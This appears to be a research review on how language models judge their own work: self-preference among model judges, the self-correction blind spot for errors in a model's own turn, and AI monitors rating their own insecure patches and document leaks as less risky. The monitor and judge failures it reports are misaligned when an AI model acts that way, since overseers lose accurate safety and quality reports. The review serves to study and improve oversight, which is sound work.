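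When a biased judge moves its own answer up the ranking, the answers it overtakes move down, which also biases the standard used for the other judges. If all eight judges raised their own answers equally, this effect would account for about 0.15 of the 1.22 places.

Ansari and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the bias. Correcting for the order of the answers left it unchanged. Dropping the five criteria and asking only for a ranking gave a bias of +1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. They also cite an earlier study in which self-preference persisted even when the criteria were yes-or-no. Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on 200 questions.

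The bias varied with the length of the text. A model's rank bias was about half a place smaller when its answer to a medical question was twice as long as usual. In a second experiment, which used simulated doctor-patient consultations, the bias was larger for longer texts. Subtracting a fixed amount from a model's scores for its own work would therefore overcorrect some texts and undercorrect others.

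The consultations also offer a limited test of whether self-preference grows as a model keeps working. Each model played the doctor in 200 cases, and the judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average bias stayed between 0.53 and 0.62 places, with no clear trend. However, the judges read transcripts, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model repeatedly reviews and revises its work in the same conversation.

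### Human scores as the standard

A judge that disagrees with other judges may be right, so *CSWBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with people. Twelve models wrote Chinese stories that switch into English in places. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored the stories out of 20 without being told which model wrote each one. Three people scored 180 of the short stories and 144 of the long ones.

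For each story, Jiang and colleagues subtract the average human score from the judge's score, then compare the results for the judge's own stories with those for other models' stories. On the short stories, Sol scored its own work 0.55 points above the human average and the other models' work 0.19 above, a difference of 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60). DeepSeek showed no such preference, with a difference of −0.11 (interval −0.41 to 0.25).

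Their comparison by family, in which Sol's stories and those of two other OpenAI models each have their own term, amounts to a simple regression:

judge's score − human score = *c* + *a* × (own) + *b* × (same family) + error.

The constant *c* measures how generously the judge scores stories from other developers. "Own" is 1 for the judge's own stories, and "same family" is 1 for stories by its developer's other models; each is 0 otherwise. For Sol on the short stories, *a* was 0.45 and *b* was 0.52.

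A wide spread of marks can look like bias in the regression. The three OpenAI models had the highest averages on the short stories, so a judge that agreed with people about which stories were better, but spread its marks more widely, would give all three an excess without favouring any of them. This objection applies less to K-Bench, because Sol's peers rated Opus as highly as Sol, yet Sol marked Opus down.

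The results for the long stories are mostly inconclusive. Sol's difference was 0.10, but its interval ran from −1.37 to 1.48 because people had scored only 12 of its stories. That range is wide enough to include a bias several times larger than the one on the short stories.

### Why the results differ

| Study and judge | Standard of comparison | Excess for own work |
|---|---|---|
| Brueckner and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | Two other judges | +0.83 out of 10 |
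| Brueckner and colleagues, Grok 4.5 | Two other judges | +0.11 out of 10 |
| Teja and colleagues, eleven models | All eleven judges | +2.6 percentage points on average, all positive |
| Ansari and colleagues, eight models, questions | Seven other judges | +1.22 places on average, all positive |
| Ansari and colleagues, eight models, consultations | Seven other judges | +0.53 to +0.62 places on average |
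| Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, short stories | Three people | +0.36 out of 20 |
| Jiang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, short stories | Three people | −0.11 out of 20, not significant |
| Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, long stories | Three people | +0.10 out of 20, not significant |
| Jiang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, long stories | Three people | −0.46 out of 20, not significant |

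Much of the variation in bias depends on which model is judging. In the medical study, the bias ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 places across judges, but only from 0.91 to 1.54 across medical specialties. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly favoured its own work in K-Bench, on the medical questions, and on the short stories. The evidence on DeepSeek is more limited because it wrote only 15 of the short stories and 12 of the long ones.

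Rankings also make small preferences look large. Sol's excess was about 16% of the gap between the best and worst models in K-Bench, about 19% on the short stories, and 58% on the medical questions. Five of the eight medical models had average ranks within 1.3 places of one another, so a slight preference between answers of similar quality could move one of those models several places. Such a preference would have its full effect on an agent that keeps only its top-ranked candidate, but might not on one that accepts anything above a fixed score.

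The number of texts also matters. The medical study and the 11 by 11 table use thousands of judgments per judge and show a positive excess for every model. The results that show no significant bias each come from about a dozen stories.

### Favouring models from the same developer

Sol's scores also favored other OpenAI models. In K-Bench, Sol ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine, whereas Grok and Qwen both ranked it fourth. Measured against the four stronger models from other developers, Luna's excess was 1.10 points, compared with 1.3 for Sol itself. On the short stories, the excess for Sol and the excess for the other OpenAI models differed by only 0.07 points, with an interval that included zero.

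In the medical study, which covers four developers, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues warn that this average includes each author's ranking of its own answer, so by itself it cannot show whether the developer's other model shares the preference. The family average and the 1.22-place gap for authors alone do allow a rough estimate, if both give every answer equal weight. On that assumption, judges from other families placed an answer about 1.4 places lower than its author did, while the developer's other model placed it only about 0.2 lower, so the other model's preference would be almost as strong as the author's.

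If so, asking a second model from the same developer to review an agent's work does little to protect against self-preference. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI's models, because the medical estimate averages all four families and may hide differences between them.

### What could produce the excess

These tables narrow the possible causes. In K-Bench and the medical study, the judges read finished work outside the conversation that produced it, with the authors' names hidden. A model can therefore favour its own work even when the work is unlabelled and doesn't appear in the model's own turn.

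Self-recognition, familiarity and shared standards all remain possible explanations. The K-Bench judges flagged 6% of Sol's results and 10% of Luna's for overstating what the model had done, compared with at least 27% for every other model. If Sol penalises overstatement more heavily than the other judges, it will favour both OpenAI models without recognising either. This evidence is uncertain, though, because Sol was one of the three judges that assigned the flags.

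Sol may also have detected real faults in its rivals' work that Grok and Qwen missed, in which case its excess would reflect better judgement. No human scored the K-Bench results, and the physicians' review of the medical answers was incomplete when Ansari and colleagues reported their findings. Brueckner and colleagues therefore say they cannot tell whether Sol's scores reflect a genuine disagreement about Luna's quality or a preference for its own family.

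More judges or more questions would make these estimates more precise but would not identify the cause. Models differ in style, knowledge and reasoning habits, so comparing answers written by different models changes all three at once. Separating their effects requires an experiment that changes one and holds the others fixed.

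## Experiments that place the same error in the model's turn or the user's

One such experiment keeps an error word for word and changes only whose turn it appears in. If a model corrects the error in the user's turn but not in its own, a lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference. Moving the error to the user's turn has a large effect when researchers planted it, but helps far less often when the model made the error itself. A 2026 study of message labels suggests that the role is only one factor.

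### One error in two positions

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui gave models questions with wrong answers, such as "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" with the answer 3. In one condition, Tsui put the wrong answer at the start of the model's reply, and the model continued from there. In the other, Tsui put it in the user's message with the question, and the model started a new reply. In Tsui's example, the model didn't correct the error in its own reply, but when the error was in the user's message, it told the user that the answer was 2.

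The benchmark has three datasets. SCLI5 contains 286 trivial questions about sums, the alphabet and which of two numbers is larger. GSM8K-SC contains solutions to 1,313 school mathematics problems, in which GPT-4.1 introduced a mistake into one step and carried it through to a wrong answer. PRM800K-SC contains solutions to 448 harder problems, with real mistakes made by language models other than those tested.

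The score is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the marking, and on a sample of 238 replies it agreed with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in 95% of cases. Tsui then defines

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is in the user's turn and in 28% when it is in the model's own turn, the ratio is 0.28 / 0.80 = 0.35 and the blind spot is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. A blind spot of 0 means the error's position makes no difference, and a negative value means the model does better when the error is in its own turn.

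Across 14 openly available models that answered without a separate reasoning stage, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy. The last column shows accuracy when the software added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Dataset | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
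| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Individual models varied widely around the averages. On the trivial questions, Llama-4-Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off corrected 0.4%. The effect also appeared outside mathematics, with four models showing an average blind spot of 62.8% on two kinds of puzzle from Tyen and colleagues' collection.

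Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even when the difference in accuracy is small. Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer on PRM800K-SC in 18.1% of cases when the error was in the user's turn and 2.0% when it was in the model's own turn, which is a blind spot of 0.89 but a drop of only 16 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller blind spot on SCLI5, 0.57, but its accuracy fell by 57 points, from 99.7% to 42.7%.

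Across the three datasets, Sonnet 4 averaged 41.4% and Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 52.5%. Few other closed models can be tested this way, because with most of them developers can't write the beginning of the model's reply.

The two conditions differ in more than the apparent author. When the error is in the model's turn, the model is continuing an unfinished reply and nobody has asked it to check anything. When the error is in the user's turn, the message is finished and the model gets a new turn in which it can solve the problem from the beginning. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of role from that of position in the turn, and limits the claim to conversational role rather than authorship. Neither condition matches an agent that asks a model to review its own earlier answer, because the answer is the model's own but the request to check it opens a new turn.

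### Why one word helps

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Adding "But" or "However" helped less, raising accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 18.3% to about 60%. The models could therefore correct many of these errors, but didn't do so without an added word.

Tsui attributes this to training data and counts how often words such as "wait", "however" and "hold on" appear in it. The median example in several widely used collections of instructions and answers contains none of them. In OpenThoughts3, a collection written by a reasoning model, the median is 170. People who write or rate example answers tend to prefer polished text, so models trained on their examples are rarely trained on answers that make a mistake and then correct it.

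Every case in the benchmark contains an error, so the test can't measure how often adding "Wait" leads a model to abandon a right answer. The models Huang and colleagues tested did this when asked to review their work. An agent doesn't know in advance which of its answers are wrong, so it can't add "Wait" only to those, and the 89.3% doesn't measure how much it would gain overall.

To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that contain corrections, and the blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces were unrelated to mathematics, so they are unlikely to have supplied knowledge the model needed for the mathematical datasets.

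| Llama-3.1-8B | User's turn, before | User's turn, after | Model's turn, before | Model's turn, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7% | 67.8% | 13.6% | 61.9% |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2% | 55.6% | 1.9% | 36.3% |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1% | 29.5% | 2.0% | 23.2% |

Most of the improvement is real, since accuracy on errors in the model's own turn rose on all three datasets. But on SCLI5 and GSM8K-SC, part of it comes from the fine-tuned model getting worse at correcting the user's errors, which shrinks the blind spot because it is calculated from the ratio of the two accuracies. With the user-turn accuracy from before fine-tuning, the remaining blind spot on GSM8K-SC would be 44% instead of 35%.

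### Changing the role inside the model

Tsui also looked for the effect in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text as the model processes it. He recorded them at the last piece of the error in both conditions and averaged the difference. If *h* stands for the activations and *N* for the number of cases, the result is

*d* = (1/*N*) Σ (*h* with the error in the model's turn − *h* with the error in the user's turn).

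This average, *d*, is a direction in activation space. Subtracting a multiple of *d* while the model processes an error in its own turn moves the activations towards their values when the error is in the user's turn, without changing the text.

Subtracting three times the direction *d* raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%. Adding *d* reduced it to zero, and subtracting a random direction of the same size left it at 1.9%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 31.4% at the same strength and to 60.8% at five times *d*. Although *d* came from GSM8K-SC, subtracting it also helped both models on PRM800K-SC and Llama on SCLI5.

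This is good causal evidence that the models' internal representation of the role affects whether they correct an error. This effect accounts for only part of the gap, since accuracy with the error in the user's turn was 65.2% for Llama and 89.5% for Qwen. Stronger steering could also reduce accuracy. Llama's accuracy on SCLI5 fell from 48.6% at three times *d* to 27.3% at five times *d*.

At that strength, Llama sometimes opened a new assistant turn before making the correction. The direction may therefore encode that a message has ended, as well as who wrote it. "Wait" seems to work differently, because it barely moved the activations along *d*. Tsui ran these tests on only two models, both small.

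### Errors the models made themselves

Planted errors show what a model can do when it knows the answer. To see how much this matters in practice, Tsui took wrong answers that three small models had produced and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own errors in the user's turn. The errors came from two collections, ProcessBench and RewardBench 2.

| Model | Kind of error | Number of errors | Right answer once shown as the user's |
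|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 198 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 172 | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 274 | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 138 | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Facts (RewardBench 2) | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts (RewardBench 2) | 130 | 10.8% |

After the change of role, the three models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of their errors. By comparison, with planted errors in the user's turn on GSM8K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B had reached the right answer in 65.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 89.5%. Harder questions explain a little of the difference, since the models corrected 10.5% to 12.5% of their errors without the two most difficult sources in ProcessBench.

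These results and the 64.5% figure measure different things. A planted error comes from outside the model, usually on a question the model can answer. The test can therefore isolate the effect of moving the error between the model's turn and the user's, but it cannot measure how often a model makes mistakes it doesn't know enough to recognise.

A natural error has the opposite limitation. Whatever caused the model to make it, such as a missing fact or a faulty habit of reasoning, may still affect the model after the text moves to the user's turn. The blind-spot formula is also uninformative here. The collection contains only errors the model left uncorrected, so the model's accuracy in its own turn is zero by construction, and the formula gives 1 whether the model corrects 1% or 99% of the errors in the user's turn.

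Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Even this range may overstate the effect of moving the error to the user's turn, because doing so also gives the model another attempt at the question. Some second attempts would succeed even if the model saw no error. Asking the question again without showing an answer would measure how many.

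A model can correct an answer without finding its mistake. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1% of them when it tried again unaided. It corrected only 12.8% when given its own guess about where the mistake was. A DeepSeek model was the most accurate in the study, answering 94% of the questions correctly, but it corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%.

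For an agent, the results on natural errors are more informative. If the two collections are typical, changing the role would remove only a small share of the errors a small model leaves in its work. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites the blind spot as a reason to review work in a new session but does not measure it directly.

### Showing a wrong claim under another label

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to how agents work by asking for a review in every condition. They added a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, to an agent's own reasoning on a problem, as if the agent had thought it. The agent then continued for two turns. They kept the cases in which the agent did not flag the claim, and told it to audit its reasoning and to name and correct any wrong intermediate result.

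The baseline adds nothing else. In the other four conditions, an identical copy of the claim appears just before the instruction: as a user message, as a user message beginning with "Wait", as the output of a calculator, or inside a block labelled "memory" in a system message. A check on every trial confirmed that the claim's wording had not changed.

The study covers 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 cases each. The tasks were arithmetic, logic puzzles generated for the study, and an existing set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. Qwen2.5-72B judged whether each reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table shows seven of the combinations, with gains over the baseline in percentage points.

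| Model and task | Baseline | User message | Calculator output | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | +26.7 | +26.7 | +53.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0.0% | +60.0 | +3.3 | +86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, generated logic | 0.0% | +93.3 | +26.7 | +76.7 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0% | +50.0 | +46.7 | +43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | +40.0 | +36.7 | +40.0 |
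| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, arithmetic | 66.7% | +6.7 | 0.0 | +23.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 76.7% | +16.7 | +3.3 | +16.7 |

At least one label produced a statistically significant gain in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the significant gains ranged from 23 to 93 points. Nine combinations remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two without a significant gain had high baselines, which left less room for improvement.

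No label was best everywhere, but the memory block usually worked best for arithmetic and a user message for logic. Starting the user message with "Wait" rarely improved results. This doesn't contradict Tsui's result, because he put the word in the model's own turn, where the model had to continue from it.

The gains apply only to claims the agent had already failed to flag, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents overlook mistakes in ordinary use.

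### How much of the gain comes from the role

The baseline contains the false claim once, and every other condition adds a second copy right next to the instruction. That copy could help simply by showing the agent where to look. Chen, Su and colleagues tested this for Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic by placing the second copy in the agent's own reasoning. They also tested a series of wrappers, starting with brackets, a "NOTE:" prefix and a neutral tag with no role, and ending with the memory block in a system message. In a separate test, they kept the system message and changed the word in the tag.

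| How the second copy appears (Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic) | Claim named as wrong |
|---|---|
| No second copy | 16.7% |
| In the agent's own reasoning | 23.3% |
| System message, meaningless tag | 30.0% |
| Square brackets, no role | 33.3% |
| "NOTE:" prefix, no role | 36.7% |
| Neutral tag, no role | 40.0% |
| User message | 43.3% |
| Calculator output | 43.3% |
| System message, tag "note" | 50.0% |
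| System message, tag "retrieved" | 63.3% |
| System message, tag "memory" | 70.0% |

Repeating the claim in the agent's reasoning added only 6.7 points, so repetition alone doesn't explain the 53-point gain from the memory block. Chen, Su and colleagues attribute 23 points to the wrapper, which separates the claim from the surrounding text, and the other 30 to the role.

That last step changes two things, because the memory block has both a system role and a meaningful tag. A system message with a meaningless tag did no better than brackets or a neutral tag with no role. A user message and a calculator output each did better than the neutral tag by 3.3 points, or one case out of 30. In this setting, the large gain seems to require a tag that identifies the kind of text, and the role by itself adds little to a clear boundary.

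Llama-3.3-70B gained much more from a plain user message, which may mean that the role matters more for that model. But the control with a second copy in the agent's own reasoning covers only Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic, so the size of the role effect remains uncertain for the other 11 combinations.

With 30 cases, chance can also change a result considerably. When Chen, Su and colleagues reran the baseline for Qwen2.5-72B, it rose from 16.7% to 30.0%. The memory condition also rose, from 70.0% to 80.0%, so the gap stayed close to 50 points.

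They conclude that the agent has no way to treat one statement in its own reasoning as a separate thing that it can reject. They call this missing property addressability. The results of general warnings are consistent with this account. When told that its previous thoughts might contain errors, or that its arithmetic might be wrong, Qwen still named at most 3.3% of the errors. It usually recomputed the answer without mentioning the false claim.

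### Naming an error and getting the answer right

Whether the agent names the error is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In the baseline, Qwen2.5-72B gave the correct final answer in 76.7% of the arithmetic cases but named the false claim in only 16.7%. Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly in 70.0% and never named the false claim. No label significantly changed the share of correct answers. Llama answered correctly most often with the calculator output (86.7%), where it named almost no errors, and least often with the memory block (56.7%), where it named the most.

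The baseline accuracy may be high because Chen, Su and colleagues added the false claim to reasoning that the agent had already completed, so the correct value could still be in the conversation. The instruction to audit also gave the agent a new turn, which Tsui's models did not get when the error was in their own reply. The two studies agree that presentation matters, but they measure different outcomes, and the one by Chen, Su and colleagues doesn't confirm that a change of role improves answers.

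One further test did find an effect on answers. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, it adopted a false claim from its own reasoning in 83.3% of cases, but adopted the same claim from a user message, calculator or memory block in at most 3.3%. Adding a single instruction to treat the memory as true raised the rate for the memory block to 70%. The 83.3% is hard to reconcile with the 76.7% of correct answers in the audited baseline, though the two tests used different selections of problems. The 83.3% also covers only one model and one task.

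Explicit corrections are still useful when an agent passes its working to another program or a person. Naming the error tells the recipient not to rely on the false intermediate result, whereas a silent recalculation leaves it in the record unmarked. But the developer must already know which statement to relabel, and Tyen and colleagues' results suggest that finding it is the hard part.

### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

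Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose an explanation based on how disturbances spread through a model. They write the model's internal state after *t* pieces of text as the previous state plus an update:

*h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ + *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, earlier text).

The Jacobian *J*ₜ describes how a small change in one state alters the next, and the product of the Jacobians, *F*, describes the effect over a whole passage. The spectral radius of *F*, written *ρ*, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Each time *F* acts on a disturbance in the leading direction, the disturbance's size is multiplied by *ρ*, so after two rounds it is 1.69 times its original size if *ρ* is 1.3, and 0.64 times if *ρ* is 0.8.

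Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has the blind spot if and only if *ρ* is at least 1. An error the model generates would then persist in its later states and make the wrong continuation look at least as likely as the right one. An error from the user would enter as ordinary text, and the model could evaluate it separately. The proof assumes that the Jacobians are bounded, that the update has the form above, and that one eigenvalue is larger than the others.

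The form of the update is doubtful. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, successive layers make this kind of addition to the state for a single piece of text. Pieces influence one another through attention, so the state for one piece is not the previous piece's state plus a correction.

The theory also doesn't match the comparison Tsui tested. It treats the model's own error as a disturbance in its internal state and the user's error as text, but in the benchmark both errors are text that the experimenter inserted. Even if such a disturbance did fade, the wrong words would still be in the conversation.

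A second theorem concerns words such as "Wait". If *κ* is the relative size of the change that the word makes to the internal state, the word should work if and only if

*κ* > (1 − *ρ*) / (1 + *ρ*).

The threshold is 0.33 when *ρ* is 0.5 and falls to zero when *ρ* reaches 1. The first theorem places the blind spot where *ρ* is above 1, but the threshold is negative there, so every word would pass. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold excludes nothing in that range. But they explain the success of "Wait" by comparing its *κ* of 0.243 with a threshold of 0.026 at *ρ* = 0.95, where their theory implies that there is no blind spot to remove. The proof also requires *κ* to be below the threshold in its calculation but above it in its conclusion.

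| Model | Estimated *ρ* | Measured blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.31 | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.22 | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 0.81 | 9.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.74 | 7.4% |

These measurements fit the prediction, but so would any quantity that differs between ordinary and reasoning models. The theory predicts only whether a blind spot exists, so the reported error of 3.2% comes from a line fitted to the data. Petrova and Vejsiu also report an average blind spot of 64.5% across the four models without any intervention, but the table gives an average of about 36%. The 64.5% is Tsui's average for a different set of 14 models, of which only Qwen2.5-7B is among these four.

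They also argue that a model can learn self-correction through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, but not from training on error-free examples. They count the DeepSeek model as an example of reinforcement learning, but its developer made it by fine-tuning a smaller model on reasoning text from a larger one. The DeepSeek model's low blind spot fits Tsui's account of training data at least as well as it fits their theory. Their theory is best treated as a conjecture until someone derives it for a real transformer and tests *ρ* on models with similar training.

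### Models that reason before answering

In *Self-Correction Bench*, reasoning models had a blind spot close to zero or below it. Qwen3-32B gives the clearest comparison because its reasoning mode can be turned on or off. Averaged over the three datasets, it corrected 4.5% of the errors in its own turn with the mode off and 89.4% with it on. Adding "Wait" with the mode off raised the rate to 79.3%. The model's stored knowledge was the same throughout, so with the mode off it missed errors mostly because it failed to use that knowledge.

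Training on reasoning text doesn't always remove the effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered SCLI5's trivial questions correctly in 90.6% of cases when the error was in the user's turn but only 46.2% when it was in its own. In the relabelling study, Chen, Su and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 named the false claim in all 57 trials, with or without a new label. Qwen3-30B, another reasoning model, did so in 53.3% of baseline cases, and the memory block raised this by 30 percentage points.

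Models may find it harder to recover from an error inside their own reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues tested models on four kinds of unhelpful thought: those that ramble, are irrelevant, address a slightly different question, or lead to a wrong answer. The models could identify most of these thoughts but struggled to recover when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning. This is close to the original blind spot, although the benchmark suggests that such models are nearly free of it.

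Other models recover from an error without visibly correcting it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model gives the right final answer even though its written reasoning contains a planted error. As in the relabelling study, a test that counts only explicit corrections would record these cases as failures.

Results on natural errors depend on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared how often reasoning models and ordinary chat models recovered after a detected failure in their work. On tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, the reasoning models recovered two to three times as often. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, the chat models recovered more often and were more accurate overall. On two sets of questions about images, the reasoning models did better mainly because they made fewer logical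 errors in the first place, with failure rates of 32% to 45%, compared with 53% to 55% for the chat models.

None of the closed models in the two role experiments is newer than 2025, so it is unknown whether the frontier models of 2026 still treat an error differently in their own turn. Tsui's version of the test is difficult to repeat on them because it requires writing the start of the model's reply, which is restricted. Relabelling a claim doesn't require this access, so developers could run that test on any model that accepts messages with different roles.

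## Experiments on whether models rate code and actions more kindly as their own

When an agent reviews its own work, it often ends by rating whether a patch is good enough to submit or whether an action is safe. Khullar and colleagues found that models rated their own code and actions more favourably when these appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation than when they appeared in a user's message. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. A later study found that authorship labels do change ratings, although the two results conflict less than they seem.

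### Separating authorship from presentation

Khullar and colleagues varied two things. The first was where the item appeared: in the same turn as the rating, in a previous turn, or in a new conversation (the baseline). The second was who had produced it, the model giving the rating or some other source. For each item *i*, the bias is

Δ(*i*) = rating in the model's own turn − rating in the baseline.

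The item is identical in both placements, so its quality and style cannot explain the difference. A positive Δ for correctness or a negative Δ for risk means the model is more lenient towards itself.

| Task | Who produced the items | What the model rates | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes for real software (SWE-bench) | The tested models | Correctness | The software's own tests |
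| Insecure patches | The tested models | Security risk, and whether to approve | Every patch has a vulnerability |
| 200 computer-use scenarios, half of them scam emails | A fixed collection | Risk | The researchers' estimates |
| Company email containing confidential documents | The tested models | Risk | None |

To get insecure patches, the researchers altered the repositories so that models would write unsafe code, and kept only the patches that contained it. They report using ten models but name eleven, ranging from Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, all from 2025 or earlier.

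### Correct and incorrect patches

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well ratings separate good items from bad ones. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated them in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn, and 0.89 when the patch and rating were in the same turn. This means that out of 100 pairs of one passing and one failing patch, the ratings would put about 1 pair in the wrong order in a new conversation, 8 with the patch in the previous turn, and 11 with both in the same turn.

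GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than those of passing ones, whereas a uniform increase would have left the AUROC unchanged. Suppose the average rating rises from 3 to 5 for failing patches and from 9 to 9.5 for passing ones. The gap between the averages shrinks from 6 points to 4.5, and this 1.5-point drop equals the average Δ for failing patches (2) minus the average Δ for passing ones (0.5).

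Some of this unevenness could come from the scale's upper limit, because a patch already rated 9 can gain only one point. If so, the unevenness is weaker evidence that models are especially lenient towards their own mistakes. The result is still harmful for an agent, since the ratings of bad patches end up closer to those of good ones.

The baseline of 0.99 may not hold for other judges. Khullar and colleagues posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, that included ratings of many models' patches. A commenter noticed that average correctness ratings differed little between the models that wrote the patches, and that most judges seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. If every judge separated passing from failing patches almost perfectly, the stronger model's patches should normally have received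 higher ratings.

### Insecure patches and risky actions

In one of the code settings, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared in its own turn. Every patch in this set contains a vulnerability, so each approval is a false acceptance. The consequences depend on the starting rate, since a fivefold increase could mean a rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%.

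Suppose 60 of an agent's 100 patches are good and its verifier accepts 90% of the good ones. If the verifier also accepts 10% of the bad patches, 54 of the 58 accepted patches are good, or 93%. If it accepts 50% of the bad patches, 54 of the 74 accepted patches are good, or 73%.

Individual ratings sometimes changed from one end of the scale to the other. In the email task, Claude Opus 4 rated some real leaks of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline but 0 when they appeared in its own turn. Changes this large in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

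The computer-use results are harder to interpret than the code results because in the baseline the model rates an action it might take, while in the other formats it rates one it has supposedly already taken. A model's ratings might change once an action has been taken, regardless of who took it. Khullar and colleagues also left out cases in which the model refused to accept that it had done something harmful or substituted a safer action. The model may have been most critical in these cases, so leaving them out could exaggerate the bias.

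An earlier abstract, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports a similar effect for actions a model didn't choose. After researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different budgets for hidden reasoning before it rated insecure code. Larger budgets did not consistently reduce the bias, though it weakened in some cases, possibly because a patch without its hidden reasoning looks less like the model's own. Reasoning nearly eliminated the blind spot for planted errors in *Self-Correction Bench*, but correcting an arithmetic slip is a different task from rating a patch, and the budget test covers only one model and one kind of rating.

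Khullar and colleagues compare these failures to collusion, in which a model deliberately conceals misbehaviour by another copy of itself. They think scheming is very unlikely to be the cause, but the effect on oversight is similar because the monitor reports an unsafe action as safe.

### Why a model's own patches gain the most

Khullar and colleagues had models rate one another's patches as well as their own, to separate the effect of authorship from that of placement. Placing a patch in the judge's turn raised its rating most when the judge had written it, and usually had little or no effect when another model had. In the baseline, judges were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards others'. The large increase therefore requires that the model wrote the patch and that the patch appears in its own turn.

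The prompt's wording alone probably doesn't explain this pattern. If the baseline prompt merely encouraged harsher ratings, a patch by another model should also be rated higher under the other prompts.

A commenter on the LessWrong summary proposed a way to confirm that judges favour their own work in the previous-turn format. If *C*(A, B) is judge A's average rating of model B's patches, then for two models

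leniency = ½[*C*(A, A) + *C*(B, B)] − ½[*C*(A, B) + *C*(B, A)].

Each model appears once as judge and once as author in each half, so differences in strictness and patch quality cancel out. Khullar and colleagues replied with the full grid of ratings, and the commenter took it as a clear yes.

As with the planted errors, a gap in knowledge cannot explain the increase. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models somehow recognise their own answers. The text is also likely to be familiar to the model that wrote it, and the ratings can't show whether recognition or familiarity raises the scores.

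A model may also tend to stick to what it has already said. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. The model then answered again after receiving advice, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice contained no new information, the model never changed it.

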